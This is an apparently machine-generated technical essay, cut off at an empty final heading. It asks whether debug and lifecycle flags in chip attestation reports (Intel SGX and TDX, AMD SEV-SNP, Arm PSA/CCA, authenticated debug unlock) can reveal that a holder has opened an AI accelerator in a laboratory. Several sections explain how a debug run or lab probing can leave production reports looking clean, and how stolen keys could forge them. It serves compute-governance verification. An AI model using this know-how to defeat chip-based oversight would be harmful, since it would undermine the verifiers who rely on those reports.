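# Debug and Lifecycle Flags as Evidence That an AI Chip Has Been Opened in a Laboratory

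## Debug ports, fuses and signed reports

Debug and lifecycle flags are values that a chip reports about itself. A debug flag shows whether the built-in paths that let an engineer examine the chip's internals are open or closed. A lifecycle flag shows the chip's recorded stage, such as manufacture, production, or return to the maker for failure analysis. Many chips can send these values in a signed message to a remote party, who can then decide how far to trust the device.

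Most uses of such messages are mundane. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023), the Internet Engineering Task Force's general description of the method, gives the example of a bank's server that refuses to deal with a machine whose state it cannot confirm. A harder use concerns AI accelerators, the chips used to train and run AI models. When one party relies on safeguards inside an accelerator that another party holds, the flags might show whether the holder has had the chip open in a laboratory. Whether they would depends on where the flags come from, which is tied to why chips have debug ports.

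### Why chips have a way in

A complex chip is very hard to test from the outside because it has vastly more internal parts than pins. Designers therefore add a second route into the circuit that normal operation doesn't use. The classic form is the scan chain, which *High-Level Approaches to Hardware Security* (2022) describes as a sequence of the chip's internal registers, which hold the circuit's working values from one clock tick to the next. During testing, extra wiring joins these registers into one long line. A tester shifts a chosen pattern in at one end, lets the circuit run, shifts the new values out at the other end and compares them with what a good chip would produce. The usual connector is a five-pin port known as JTAG, after the Joint Test Action Group, with one pin each for the clock, mode selection, reset, data in and data out.

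Software engineers use the same port to debug programs. When a program crashes on a new chip, they halt the processor, look at its registers and memory, perhaps change a value, and let it continue. *Securing the debug interface of your devices* (2022), a guide from Arm, the British firm whose processor designs many other companies use in their chips, explains that a debugger needs low-level access to the hardware, and that this access can extend to memory that the chip otherwise reserves for its security functions.

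A debug interface is a port or circuit, such as JTAG, through which an engineer can halt a chip and read or change its internal state. A test mode is a state of the chip, used in manufacture or failure analysis, that exposes internal registers and memories. OpenTitan's *Device Life Cycle*, which documents an open-source design for a security chip, describes separate switches for the two: one covers scan-based manufacturing tests, and the other covers control of the processor through JTAG. A chip can therefore have its test modes disabled and its debug interface open, and some chips are configured this way on purpose.

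According to MITRE's *CWE-1191*, an entry in a public catalogue of hardware and software weaknesses, JTAG is in nearly every product and may give access to almost all the information in a device. Someone who finds the port unguarded can read and change memory, run unauthorised code and bypass the chip's other protections. MITRE included this weakness in its 2021 and 2025 lists of the most important hardware weaknesses. Arm warns that a stranger could copy the firmware (the low-level software that runs the device), alter it without permission, take cryptographic keys, or use the compromised device to attack others. On an accelerator, the same access could reach the keys and firmware on which any built-in safeguard depends.

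Makers therefore close these paths before they sell the chip. The simplest way is to leave the scan chain's contacts unconnected when the chip is packaged. Some designers hide the debug pins in the inner layers of the circuit board, which MITRE treats as a workaround for chips that have no real access control. Older systems require a password, which Arm now considers inadequate. In newer ones, the chip issues a challenge, and only an engineer with the right cryptographic credentials can produce the response that unlocks it. Makers can also close the path with a fuse. *High-Level Approaches to Hardware Security* warns that such protections can still fail against somebody who has the chip and enough time, and a party trying to get into an accelerator it holds is in that position.

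### Fuses, production parts and development parts

A fuse is a one-time-programmable bit on the chip. The maker can change it once, and nothing in the chip's normal operation can change it back. Makers use fuses to store the chip's identity, its secret keys and what it permits, because these should survive every restart and software update. A large chip has a bank of fuses. Caliptra is an open design for the security core of chips in cloud data centres, from an industry group called the CHIPS Alliance. The group's *Caliptra Subsystem Provisioning Guide* describes a fuse bank that the manufacturer has to fill while making the chip. Some of those fuses record the lifecycle state, and that state controls which debug functions work.

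Fuses also distinguish production parts from development parts, which can come off the same production line with identical circuits. In the OpenTitan scheme, a chip under factory test has a working processor, debug interface and test functions, plus a back door into the permanent memory that bypasses the normal protections. When testing ends, the maker writes fuses that make the chip either a development part or a production part. Development parts go to engineers who write software for the chip, and they keep the processor and debug interface but lose the test functions and the memory back door. Production parts go to customers and keep only the processor. Neither kind can later become the other.

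A few bits determine whether a debugger can halt and inspect a chip. A remote party would care about this setting because, if a safeguard runs on a development part, whoever holds the part can watch the safeguard work and probably change what it does without a laboratory.

Makers disagree about whether a production part should ever allow debug access again. Arm describes designs in which an authorised engineer can unlock one. OpenTitan rules out a temporary unlock for production parts, partly because the chip would need extra mechanisms to limit how long the unlock lasts and to stop anybody from replaying an old authorisation. The other reason is that once debug is open, an outside party can take over the device without the processor detecting it, so software on that processor would be unable to report the takeover. OpenTitan instead allows some production parts to move irreversibly into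 a return state when they go back to the maker for failure analysis.

### The part that everything else relies on

A chip's report on its own state can be no more reliable than the component that produces it. That component is the root of trust, the hardware and first code on a chip, which every later check assumes to be working correctly. America's National Institute of Standards and Technology defines *roots of trust* in its glossary as "highly reliable" hardware, firmware and software that perform specific, critical security functions. It adds that they must be secure by design because everything else relies on them from the start.

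Birkholz and colleagues show how the reliance builds up in a device that starts in layers. Code in read-only memory runs first and measures the next program, the bootloader, before handing over to it. Measuring usually means computing a short cryptographic fingerprint of the code. The bootloader then measures the operating system kernel before starting it. Nothing measures the bottom layer, the code in read-only memory, so somebody, normally the manufacturer, has to vouch for it. Birkholz and colleagues write that "roots of trust" in most cases refers to these unmeasured components.

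Although a change to the kernel produces a different fingerprint, a physical change made to the root of trust in a laboratory might leave no sign in the report, because the altered part would generate that report.

### How a chip reports on itself

The exchange in which a chip sends a signed account of its state is remote attestation. The message is an attestation report, and the party that checks it is the verifier. The verifier may be working for somebody else, such as a customer or a regulator, who acts on the outcome. In the common arrangement the exchange goes like this:

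1. The verifier generates an unpredictable number, a nonce, and sends it to the chip. Without it, the holder could save a good report from last year and send it again.
2. A protected part of the chip gathers the facts. It reads registers and settings, and it takes measurements of the code or collects the ones already made. Each fact goes into the report as a claim, a named field with a value. Debug status can be one of them: Lundblade, Mandyam and colleagues (2025), in *The Entity Attestation Token (EAT)*, an internet standard for such reports, define a field for it that covers JTAG and other diagnostic hardware on the chip.
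3. The chip adds the nonce to the claims and signs the whole set with its attestation key, a private key that should never leave the chip.
4. The verifier checks that its own number came back and that the signature is valid. It also has to know that the key belongs to a genuine chip, so it looks at the certificate, a signed statement that ties the matching public key to a particular device. Another certificate backs that one, and so on up a chain that ends at a root certificate of the manufacturer, which the verifier already holds. It checks along the way that nobody has revoked any of them.
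5. The verifier compares the claims with reference values, the values that the manufacturer says a genuine and correctly configured chip should report. The test need not be strict equality. Birkholz and colleagues also allow for a permitted range or a set of acceptable values. The verifier then passes its result to whoever has to make the decision.

Working accelerators do something very close to this. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, by Gu, Valdez and colleagues, traces the exchange on Nvidia's H100 from an identity key in the chip's fuses to the final comparison.

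When a check succeeds, the returned number proves that the chip signed the report after the verifier's request, but not that it gathered the facts after the request. Birkholz and colleagues note that a device may record values when it starts up, store them, and sign them much later, and they leave it to the signer to make sure that the values still hold. The device's state can also change immediately after it signs. A debug claim in a new report could therefore be an old reading, and a verifier has to know the chip's design to tell.

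The attestation key is the other weak spot. Anyone who obtains a copy can write a report that makes any claims and still passes every step of the check, at least until the manufacturer revokes the certificate. Birkholz and colleagues call the secrecy of this key vital for that reason. The key is stored inside the chip, which is held by the party whose conduct the report is supposed to reveal.

### What a laboratory can do to a chip

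Invasive analysis means opening a chip's package or disturbing its circuit in a laboratory to learn or change what the chip holds. Manufacturers routinely do this to find out why a chip failed. Others do it to copy a design, extract keys, or learn how a protection works and defeat it.

Laboratory work on a chip takes a few forms. Opening the package exposes the silicon, which yields little on its own but is necessary for much of the other work. Probing makes electrical contact with wires inside the chip to read signals that never reach a pin or to force a signal to a chosen value. Imaging recovers the layout of the circuit and sometimes the contents of a memory. Induced faults are deliberate disturbances, for instance of the power supply or the clock, that make the chip compute wrongly at a critical moment, usually to get past a check such as the one that keeps a debug interface closed. Some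 faults can be induced without opening the package. Birkholz and colleagues list opened packages and induced faults among the attacks that a highly protected device should resist. They also list the recording of power use and radio emissions, which can reveal secrets but isn't invasive analysis when done only from outside.

All this is difficult on a modern accelerator. Gu and colleagues think that trying to open the package and probe inside would probably damage the silicon permanently, and they exclude such attacks from the threat model for Nvidia's protected computing mode. That assumption seems fair for a cloud customer worried about a dishonest technician, but it is much weaker when the attacker is a government with thousands of accelerators, which can ruin some of them while learning how to do it.

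The debug interface matters because it could spare the analyst most of this trouble. An open port gives access to registers and memory through a cable, and the chip still works afterwards.

### Chips in somebody else's hands

Several proposals for governing AI would build safeguards into accelerators to limit what the chips do or to let outsiders verify how their holders use them. But the holder may be the party with the most to gain from breaking those safeguards. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) warns that AI developers and governments may be strongly motivated to tamper, because secretly evading such a mechanism could bring large economic or military advantages. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) values on-chip mechanisms for the view they give of a chip's code and data, but describes the hardware security problems as severe and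 unsolved. One of these problems is that an untrusted party may control the room the chips are in, for which the paper suggests physical monitoring, such as tamper-evident security cameras.

If nobody can make a chip impossible to open, the fallback is to make opening it detectable. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) argues that tamper resistance has to leave evidence against the strongest adversaries, but only has to make cheating cost more than complying against weaker ones. The model is the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose nuclear safeguards rely on tampering being detectable. But the proposed evidence comes from inspecting chips, cutting them open to look at a cross-section, or finding inconsistencies in a registry, so somebody has to travel to the site, sacrifice a chip, or keep very good records.

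Checking a flag in an attestation report would be far cheaper than inspecting chips in person, since a verifier could query every accelerator in a data centre remotely every day. The optimistic argument is that a holder who wants to study or alter a safeguard has to get inside the chip, that the practical way in is the debug interface, that opening it changes a fuse or a register, and that the root of trust will copy the changed value into the next signed report. This argument depends on the third step, and it fails if someone can open a debug path without leaving a trace that the chip will report.

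## Permission to debug a program is different from an opened chip

Intel processors include a field called DEBUG in their signed reports, and AMD processors have an equivalent. The field records a choice that someone made when starting one program or one virtual machine. Software alone can make that choice on a chip that nobody has touched, so the field is not the changed value that the optimistic argument requires as evidence of an opened chip.

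The field exists because confidential computing, the practice of running a program on a machine without trusting the people who operate it, also blocks debuggers. The processor sets aside some memory and keeps the rest of the machine's software out of it, including the operating system and any debugger. Designers therefore added a permission that lets outside software in, so that developers can investigate crashes. The processor includes the permission in its signed report so that a remote party can tell a program under test from a protected one.

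Intel's DEBUG bit applies to a program, whereas the debug field in the Entity Attestation Token applies to the chip's debug interface. A verifier in an AI data centre could encounter both kinds of flag, because general-purpose processors run the servers that hold the accelerators, and Nvidia's accelerators have their own developer setting, called DevTools mode.

### How an SGX enclave gets its DEBUG bit

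Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX) protect part of a program, which Intel calls an enclave. Intel (2023), in its *Software Developer's Manual*, describes how the host's system software builds an enclave with a series of special processor instructions:

1. The host runs ECREATE and gives the processor a control structure with the enclave's address, size and attributes. The attributes field is 16 bytes long, and DEBUG is bit 1 of it, counting from 0. The processor keeps this structure in protected memory, where no software can access it directly.
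2. The host copies in the enclave's code and data one page at a time with EADD. It then runs EEXTEND to measure the contents, 256 bytes at a go, and the processor adds each piece to a running hash.
3. The host runs EINIT. The processor compares what the host has built with a structure that the enclave's developer signed in advance. That structure contains the expected hash, the attributes that the developer requires, and a mask that selects which attributes the processor has to enforce. If anything fails to match, the enclave never starts.

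Two parties therefore control the bit. The host requests debug mode, and the developer can forbid it by requiring DEBUG=0 and including that bit in the mask. If the developer leaves the bit out of the mask, the host can start the same signed enclave in either mode. To switch modes later, the host has to shut the enclave down and rebuild it, because it can't write to the control structure of a running enclave.

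### What a debugger can do once the bit is 1

The bit enables two instructions, EDBGRD to read enclave memory and EDBGWR to write it. The February 2026 edition of Intel's manual still lists both (Intel, 2026). According to Intel's *EDBGRD* reference page, the instruction copies eight bytes from an enclave page into an ordinary register in 64-bit mode. A debugger repeats it to read larger amounts of memory.

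According to another copy of the *EDBGRD* page, the processor raises a fault if the memory page being read belongs to an enclave that isn't in debug mode. It also blocks the read unless the caller runs at the highest privilege level, where the operating system kernel runs. But it ignores the enclave's read and write permissions, so the debugger can read even a page that the enclave's code can't.

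The debugger can also set breakpoints and step through the enclave one instruction at a time if the thread's DBGOPTIN flag is set. The processor clears this flag when the host adds the thread, and a debugger can turn it on only if the enclave's DEBUG bit is 1. In a production enclave, the processor makes everything from entry to exit look like a single instruction to any debugging tool outside.

All of this happens in software, on a chip with its package intact and its JTAG port closed.

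### The bit in the report

An enclave requests a report with the EREPORT instruction. The processor fills in most of the fields itself and copies the attributes from the control structure to byte 48 of the report. The enclave supplies the 64-byte REPORTDATA field, which it can use to return a verifier's nonce along with any result. The processor then adds an authentication code that only another enclave on the same chip can check. *SinClave* (2023) explains that a special quoting enclave has to turn the report into a quote before a remote party can verify it.

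Sources disagree about whether a verifier who checks the enclave's hash has also checked its debug mode. *SGXIO* (2017), a proposal for connecting SGX enclaves securely to input and output devices, claims that debug and production versions of an enclave have different hashes. One passage of Intel's manual seems to support this, since it lists the attributes among the things that the hash reflects. But an Intel white paper on debug and build configurations states that the processor doesn't measure the debug bit, so the two versions can have the same hash. It explains that debugging is simpler when the reports look alike.

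The white paper is probably right. The developer signs one expected hash, and if the debug bit changed that hash, one signed structure could not serve both modes. If so, a verifier who compares the hash and ignores byte 48 will accept an enclave whose memory is open to the host. Reading the bit is easy, and it is safe whichever account is correct.

### Why a debug enclave can't read production secrets

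A dishonest host might try to bypass the verifier. Suppose a production enclave has encrypted a file and stored it on the host's disk, which Intel calls sealing. The host could start the same enclave again with DEBUG=1, give it the file, and try to read the decrypted contents from memory.

This fails because of how the processor makes the sealing key. The enclave requests a key with the instruction EGETKEY, and the processor derives one from several inputs, roughly as follows:

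`sealing key = f(chip secret, enclave identity, selected attributes, version numbers)`

The chip secret comes from keys that Intel's manufacturing process puts into each processor. The identity is either the enclave's hash or the identity of its signer, depending on the request. The processor always produces the same key from the same inputs, so an enclave can open its own files after a restart. Changing any input produces a different key.

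The request also contains a mask that selects which attributes are used to calculate the key. According to Intel's white paper, the same enclave gets different keys in debug and production modes, and neither version can read data sealed by the other. The processor must therefore include the DEBUG bit whatever the mask contains. Otherwise, a debug enclave could obtain the production key by leaving that bit out of the calculation.

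This protection works without a verifier because the host ends up with the wrong key. It applies only between two modes of an enclave. Some chips change their keys when someone unlocks the hardware debug interface, but that is a separate mechanism.

### The same permission for a virtual machine

Intel's newer Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) protect a whole virtual machine, which Intel calls a trust domain, from the host software that runs it. Each trust domain has an 8-byte attributes field. The call that initialises the domain sets this field, which is read-only afterwards, according to Intel's tables for the TDX module, the software that manages trust domains. In Linux code committed by Shutsemau, bit 0 of the field is the debug permission.

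The effect is much the same as in SGX. According to Intel's tables, the host can read and write CR0, a register that controls a processor's basic operating mode, in a debug domain but has no access to it in a production domain. Sathyanarayanan, who proposed a Linux function for detecting debug mode in 2021, described a debuggable domain as "by nature, untrusted". He noted that the attributes are part of the domain's report, so anyone who receives the report can learn that the domain is debuggable.

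TDX has another debug flag that is easy to confuse with this one. The TDX module has its own attributes, and another Intel table shows that bit 31 of these is 0 for a production module and 1 for a debug module. That flag applies to every domain the module manages, but it still describes software. In a Linux patch, Li renamed the domain attributes because the old names might mislead people into thinking the attributes applied to TDX as a whole.

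In AMD's version of the technology, SEV-SNP, each virtual machine has a guest policy, a set of rules that includes whether the host may debug the machine. Linux kernel documentation for the wider SEV family describes the user supplying this policy when creating the virtual machine's encryption context. In an earlier generation of SEV, the host could see the policy but could not loosen it without detection, because changing any policy bit produces a bad measurement, according to *AMD Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV)*, part of the documentation for the QEMU virtual machine software. In SEV-SNP, the signed report has a policy field. IETF's *CoRIM-SEV* (2024), a draft format for the reference values of such reports, assigns the lowest 16 bits of that field to a minimum version number, so the permissions, including debug, are in the higher bits.

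| Technology | What the flag covers | Where the permission is | When someone chooses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel SGX | One enclave | Bit 1 of the 16-byte attributes, which start at byte 48 of the report | At ECREATE, with a check at EINIT |
| Intel TDX | One virtual machine | Bit 0 of the 8-byte attributes | When the host initialises the trust domain |
| AMD SEV-SNP | One virtual machine | Guest policy, above the 16-bit version number | When the host creates the machine's encryption context |

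### A valid report with DEBUG=1

Suppose a data centre operator has agreed to run a small logging program in an SGX enclave to count the jobs that go to a rack of AI accelerators. An outside verifier sends a nonce, and the enclave returns a report with the nonce and the current count in REPORTDATA. The signature is valid and the hash matches the expected value.

The verifier then reads byte 48. A 64-bit production enclave would normally have the value 5 there, which is 1 because the enclave has started properly plus 4 because it runs in 64-bit mode. This report has a 7, and the extra 2 is the DEBUG bit.

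The operator's system software can therefore read and write this enclave's memory. Write access does more damage in this example, because the host could have changed the count just before the enclave put it in the report, and the processor would still have authenticated the altered number. The verifier should discard the count, send the enclave no secrets, and ask the developer why the signed structure allowed debug mode.

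The bit grants permission but doesn't record whether anyone used it, so it doesn't show that the operator did any of this. Other enclaves on the same processor may be in production mode, with their memory still closed to the host. The debug copy of the logging program also can't unseal anything that a production copy sealed earlier.

The report also gives no reason to think that anyone connected a cable to a hardware port or opened the package. A brand-new processor would produce the same 7 if its owner started the enclave the same way. The explanation is usually ordinary. In one of Intel's *Video Series* on SGX, the presenter tells developers that they are probably using debug mode while they work on a program, and that the processor will launch any debug enclave. For some years many developers had few alternatives, because Intel required a licence for production enclaves. *SGXIO* describes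 an evaluation kit that could approve only debug enclaves. Intel has since removed the old launch system and its list of approved signers from its Linux software, but an operator can still install a test build by mistake.

The remedy also shows that the bit has little to do with the chip's physical condition. The operator shuts the enclave down and restarts it in production mode, and the next report has a 5, but a restart would not repair an opened package.

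### DEBUG=0 from a chip that has been in a laboratory

Now suppose the operator takes the processor from that server to a laboratory. Technicians open the package, photograph the circuit and probe some of its wires, and the processor still works afterwards. The operator puts it back in the server and starts the logging enclave in production mode.

The host sets the enclave's debug bit to 0 at ECREATE. At EINIT, the processor checks that the developer requires a 0 and lets the enclave start. EREPORT copies the bit into the report, which the quoting enclave turns into a signed quote. The verifier receives a valid signature and an attributes value of 5, in which the debug bit is 0. No step in this process inspects the package, the debug port or the fuses.

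The 0 is accurate, because the processor would reject EDBGRD if the host ran it on this enclave. But the verifier would have received the same 0 if the processor had never left the rack, so the bit can't distinguish the two histories. The 0 can be accurate even while a technician reads the enclave's data from a wire inside the chip, because probing the wire doesn't use EDBGRD or change the bit.

The other fields in an SGX report contain the enclave's hash, its signer, various product and version numbers, its configuration and the data that the enclave supplied. The chip's security version comes closest to describing the chip itself, and it reflects the processor's microcode (its updatable internal instructions) and certain authenticated code modules. No field listed in the 2023 manual records the state of a hardware debug port, a lifecycle state or the condition of the package.

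DEBUG=0 is weak evidence even of what the operator has done in software. If the developer's signature allows debug mode, the operator could run the logging program in that mode, use invented jobs to learn how it counts, and then start a production copy. The processor creates a new control structure for each enclave, so the production copy's report would contain DEBUG=0 and no trace of the earlier debug run.

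According to *SinClave*, Intel burns two keys into the die of SGX processors during manufacturing, and the keys that protect and authenticate an enclave ultimately depend on secrets of this kind. Laboratory technicians who recovered these secrets might in principle also be able to forge the 0, which would be worse than leaving the bit uninformative.

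## Lifecycle states and how a closed chip is reopened

A chip's lifecycle state is a better candidate for the optimistic argument than an enclave's DEBUG bit, because the state applies to the whole chip and the holder can't change it by restarting software.

Chip makers normally store the lifecycle state in fuses, so it changes mainly in one direction. Suppose a simple chip has three lifecycle fuses, which all read 0 when the chip comes off the production line. The maker burns one fuse at the end of factory testing, another before selling the chip, and the last when the chip is taken out of service. The state therefore goes from 000 to 001, 011 and finally 111. It can't go from 011 back to 001, because that would require repairing a burned fuse.

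Makers don't want a chip to be able to return to an earlier lifecycle state. The factory's test functions can read almost anything on the chip, which is harmless while the chip has no secrets. Once the maker has installed the production keys, a way back to the test state would let a thief read them. Retirement also has to be permanent, because a retired chip's secrets may have leaked and nobody should be able to put it back into service under its old identity.

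A temporary debug session has to leave the chip as it was, but a burned fuse can't be restored. Part of the chip's state must therefore be held in something that can change back, such as a register. The *Platform Security Model* (Arm, 2023) accordingly allows a chip's security state to depend on its software versions and the current status of its debug ports, as well as on the product's lifecycle stage.

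### The states in Arm's model

Arm publishes specifications for the whole path from the debug signals inside a chip to the lifecycle number in its attestation report. Arm's security model describes a generic lifecycle, which each chip designer adapts.

A chip starts in assembly and test, where its debug ports may be open but it must not yet contain production keys. The factory then locks the chip down and moves it to provisioning. There, the factory installs the production keys, locks them against changes, and closes or guards the debug ports. A second lockdown takes the chip to the Secured state, where it spends most of its life. The root of trust can use the keys only in this state. Arm's diagram has no arrow back across either lockdown.

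From Secured, the chip can enter one of two debug states or be retired to Decommissioned. Arm requires the chip to reset whenever it enters or leaves a state in which it can attest. The reset must remove the earlier state's data or make it inaccessible, including any keys derived in that state, so that someone who later debugs the chip can't read them from memory.

A chip may leave the decommissioned state only if a full factory reset makes it indistinguishable from a new one, with a new set of keys. Arm treats the result as a new device. A verifier with a list of known accelerators would see an old identity disappear and an unknown one appear.

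### The signals that permit debug

Many Arm processors divide their work between a secure world, which runs a small amount of trusted code, and a non-secure world, which runs the operating system and applications. Arm's *Authenticated Debug Access Control* (2022), a specification for unlocking debug interfaces, lists four standard signals that control a debugger's access to each processor:

| Signal | World | Kind of debug | Other signal it needs |
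|---|---|---|---|
| DBGEN | Non-secure | Invasive | None |
| NIDEN | Non-secure | Non-invasive | None |
| SPIDEN | Secure | Invasive | DBGEN |
| SPNIDEN | Secure | Non-invasive | NIDEN or DBGEN |

In this table, invasive debug lets an engineer interfere with the processor, for instance by halting it, while non-invasive debug only observes, for instance by tracing which instructions run. Both work through a cable on an intact chip, so "invasive" here does not mean that the chip has been physically opened, as it would in a laboratory.

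In the Secured state all four signals are off by default. Turning on DBGEN alone would let an engineer halt the operating system but not the secure world. Processors on the same chip may each have their own set of signals or share one.

These signals don't control every form of debug access. Some chips have an access port that connects directly to the internal bus, so a debugger can read memory without going through a processor. That port has its own enable signal, which Arm requires larger systems of this kind to turn off in the Secured state. Designers can also add their own signals, such as one that controls whether a cryptographic unit may use the chip's unique keys.

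### The number in the report

A remote verifier receives none of these signals directly, only a much shorter summary. *Arm's Platform Security Architecture (PSA) Attestation Token* (Tschofenig, Frost and colleagues, 2025) defines a report format for chips that follow Arm's security specifications. Every report in this format must contain a lifecycle claim, which is separate from the general debug-status claim in the Entity Attestation Token.

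The claim is a 16-bit number. Its upper byte gives the lifecycle state, and each maker can define its own meaning for the lower byte. Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA), which protects virtual machines called realms from the software that hosts them, has a matching claim with the same ranges. Frost, Fossati and Mandyam (2026), in *Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture Reference Attestation Token*, set it out in a draft. The values below are in hexadecimal:

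| Range | PSA report | CCA report |
|---|---|---|
| 0x0000–0x00ff | Unknown, which must never occur | Unknown, which must never occur |
| 0x1000–0x10ff | Assembly and test | Assembly and test |
| 0x2000–0x20ff | Provisioning of the root of trust | Provisioning of the platform |
| 0x3000–0x30ff | Secured | Secured |
| 0x4000–0x40ff | Debug outside the root of trust | Debug of the realm manager |
| 0x5000–0x50ff | Recoverable debug of the root of trust | Recoverable debug of the root world |
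| 0x6000–0x60ff | Decommissioned | Decommissioned |

A verifier should look at the upper byte alone when it checks the state, because 0x3000 and 0x3007 both mean Secured.

These numbers can't be a direct copy of the fuses, because going from 0x30 to 0x40 in the upper byte sets one bit and clears two others, and a fuse can change in only one direction. Something in the root of trust has to combine the permanent and temporary parts of the state and translate them into a number. If that part of the chip is faulty or somebody else controls it, the number can be wrong even when the fuses are right.

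Both documents also label the 0x4000 range inconsistently. In the PSA document, the diagram and the range name identify it as debug outside the root of trust, but a table labels it non-recoverable debug of the root of trust. The text of the CCA draft describes debug of the realm manager as "always recoverable" and assigns it to the 0x4000 range, but the draft's table labels that range non-recoverable. The tables are probably wrong, since the text, diagrams and range names mostly agree. A verifier written from the tables alone could reject chips whose reports are sound.

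### What each kind of debug exposes

The top three ranges differ in how much of the chip the debugger can access and whether the chip can be trusted during and after the session.

In the state that allows debugging outside the root of trust (0x40xx), an engineer can examine the operating system and applications but cannot reach the code that produces attestation reports. The chip can therefore report its debug state reliably. According to Tschofenig and colleagues, a verifier can trust a report only in this state and the Secured state. That trust does not extend to a safeguard that runs as ordinary software on the chip, which would be open to the debugger.

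This range covers a recoverable state, from which the chip can return to Secured after a reset, and a non-recoverable state, from which it can only move to Decommissioned. Arm doesn't count the non-recoverable state as one in which the chip can validly attest, even though the root of trust must still be intact. Both states have the same upper byte, so a verifier would have to learn which one applies from the maker, who might use the lower byte to distinguish them.

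Recoverable debug of the root of trust (0x50xx) may let the debugger change how the root of trust behaves during the session, including the code that fills in the report. If the chip still let that code sign, the debugger could replace 0x5000 with 0x3000, so a verifier can't rely on a report from this state. The state is recoverable because the debugger can't get at the underlying secrets, such as the attestation key and the chip's unique key. Arm's storage requirements, for example, refer to keys that are unavailable in this state. Since the secrets are safe, a reset into clean code is enough to make the chip trustworthy again.

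If debug of the root of trust exposes those secrets, a reset can't undo the damage, and the chip has to go to Decommissioned (0x60xx). In the CCA draft, which case applies depends on the hardware. Frost and colleagues treat debug of the root world, the most privileged part of a CCA chip, as recoverable if the chip has a separate security subsystem to manage its identity and lifecycle. Without one, root-world debug is usually non-recoverable and the chip should report itself as decommissioned. In a presentation on its own version of the subsystem, the Runtime Security Engine, Arm (2023) describes a dedicated processor with a manager that handles lifecycle states, one-time-programmable memory and the debug access signals for the rest of the chip.

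A valid report containing 0x6000, the code for a decommissioned chip, would be unusual because Arm recommends making such a chip's production secrets permanently inaccessible so that it can no longer attest. A verifier is more likely to see the chip stop responding, which a failed power supply would also cause.

### An authenticated unlock, step by step

Suppose an accelerator in the Secured state keeps crashing and an engineer wants to look inside it. Under Arm's debug specification, the engineer connects a computer to the chip's debug port. Nearly everything behind the port is closed, but the chip keeps a small mailbox available for requests. The exchange then goes like this:

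1. The computer can ask the chip to describe itself. The answer may include the chip's model, its 128-bit identifier and its lifecycle state, which help a signer to decide what to authorise.
2. The computer asks to start, and the chip sends a 256-bit challenge. Arm prefers a random number, but also allows weaker mixtures, such as a serial number with a counter, as long as the challenge differs between chips and between attempts.
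3. Somebody with the right private key signs an authorisation, which Arm calls a token. It lists the permissions that the engineer wants, and the signature covers both the list and the challenge. The engineer can't reuse the token tomorrow or on another chip.
4. The computer sends a chain of certificates followed by the token. The chip compares the first certificate's public key with a value that the maker stored in permanent memory. It then checks each signature in turn, ending with the one on the token.
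5. The chip checks whether the certificates apply to it. Their issuers can limit them to one family of chips, one individual chip, one lifecycle state, or a value that the device maker has chosen. A field of zeros sets no limit. The chip refuses the request if a limit doesn't match, or if two certificates set different limits in the same field.
6. The chip calculates which permissions to grant and changes its debug signals to match.

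The calculation in the last step combines the engineer's request with two sets of restrictions:

`granted = (requested AND certificate masks AND chip mask) OR (fixed values AND NOT chip mask)`

Real requests have 128 permission bits, and one permission may control several signals. A simplified example uses four bits, for SPNIDEN, SPIDEN, NIDEN and DBGEN in that order. The engineer requests everything, 1111. The certificates allow 0111, which rules out SPNIDEN. The chip's own mask is 1011 because the maker fixed SPIDEN at 0 in the factory, so no certificate can control it. The result is 0011. The engineer can halt and trace the non-secure world but gets no access to the secure one.

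If the maker had fixed SPIDEN at 1, the result would have been 0111, and the engineer would have gained invasive access to the secure world even if every certificate forbade it. Anyone who relies on this scheme therefore needs to know both the chip's fixed values and who can sign certificates.

The limits in a debug certificate determine how much damage a stolen key can do. In an example from its community site, Arm ties a certificate to the identifier of a single chip, so someone who steals the matching key can open only that chip. If the issuer leaves all the limits at zero, meaning none applies, the thief can open every chip that accepts the same root certificate, within the permissions the certificates allow.

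### Openings that end and openings that don't

Most authorised openings are temporary. A cold reset starts the chip from power-on and, in the Secured state, should close everything the engineer opened. A warm reset restarts the chip without returning it to power-on. Arm recommends keeping the permissions through a warm reset if the design allows, so that the engineer can debug start-up without authenticating again. Some chips also support a command that closes debug without a reset.

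Trusted Firmware-M, an open-source firmware project, implements this for Arm's Runtime Security Engine. According to its *ADAC implementation for RSE platform*, the first boot code has little memory and can't be updated, so a flaw in its authentication would be permanent. A service that runs later therefore checks the engineer's credentials, records the result in a register that survives a reset, and resets the chip. Early boot code then reads the register, opens the permitted signals and locks the settings for that power cycle. When the engineer finishes, the service records the change and resets the chip again, and the boot code closes the signals.

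The design requires the CCA attestation report to differ whenever any CCA component is open for debug. However, only two of the chip's six debug zones belong to CCA. The requirement doesn't cover the other four, which may also open without a reset if the platform's policy permits it. A verifier that reads only the CCA report could miss a debug session in one of those four zones.

Once a recoverable session has ended, the chip is in the Secured state again and its lifecycle claim goes back to 0x30xx.

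Opening a chip permanently involves changing its lifecycle state in a way the chip can't reverse. Arm's certificate format has a special type for one such change, the move into the return state. Arm's specification also has an optional command for requesting other lifecycle changes, which a chip can reject if the engineer hasn't authenticated properly.

### The return state

A chip enters the return state, or RMA ("return merchandise authorisation"), for failure analysis. Engineers may then need both the test modes and the debug interface, since the fault could be anywhere in the chip.

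The chip should erase its keys on entering this state, before any of the test modes open, so that the people who examine it cannot read them. The customer's stored data might depend on the chip's unique key, and a thief could use the attestation key to forge reports. Arm allows a group of identical devices to share an attestation key, so a thief could use one returned chip from such a group to forge reports for all of them. Without erasure, a dishonest holder with an accomplice in the maker's repair laboratory would also have a good reason to claim falsely that a chip was faulty.

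To erase a key stored in fuses, a chip can either burn the remaining unburned bits, which leaves a row of identical values, or permanently block the circuit that reads the key. Arm accepts either method when a chip enters the Decommissioned state. Blocking is enough against an attached debugger, but it leaves the original pattern in the silicon, where a laboratory might be able to image it. Destroying the key is therefore better for an accelerator whose holder may have such a laboratory.

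Arm's debug certificates have a separate value for the return state, but the PSA and CCA claims don't. Arm allows sub-states that keep the properties of their parent state, so a maker could report the return state as, for example, Decommissioned with a special lower byte. But a returned chip that has erased its attestation key can't sign anything under its old identity, so the verifier would probably receive no report.

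### The signer's log

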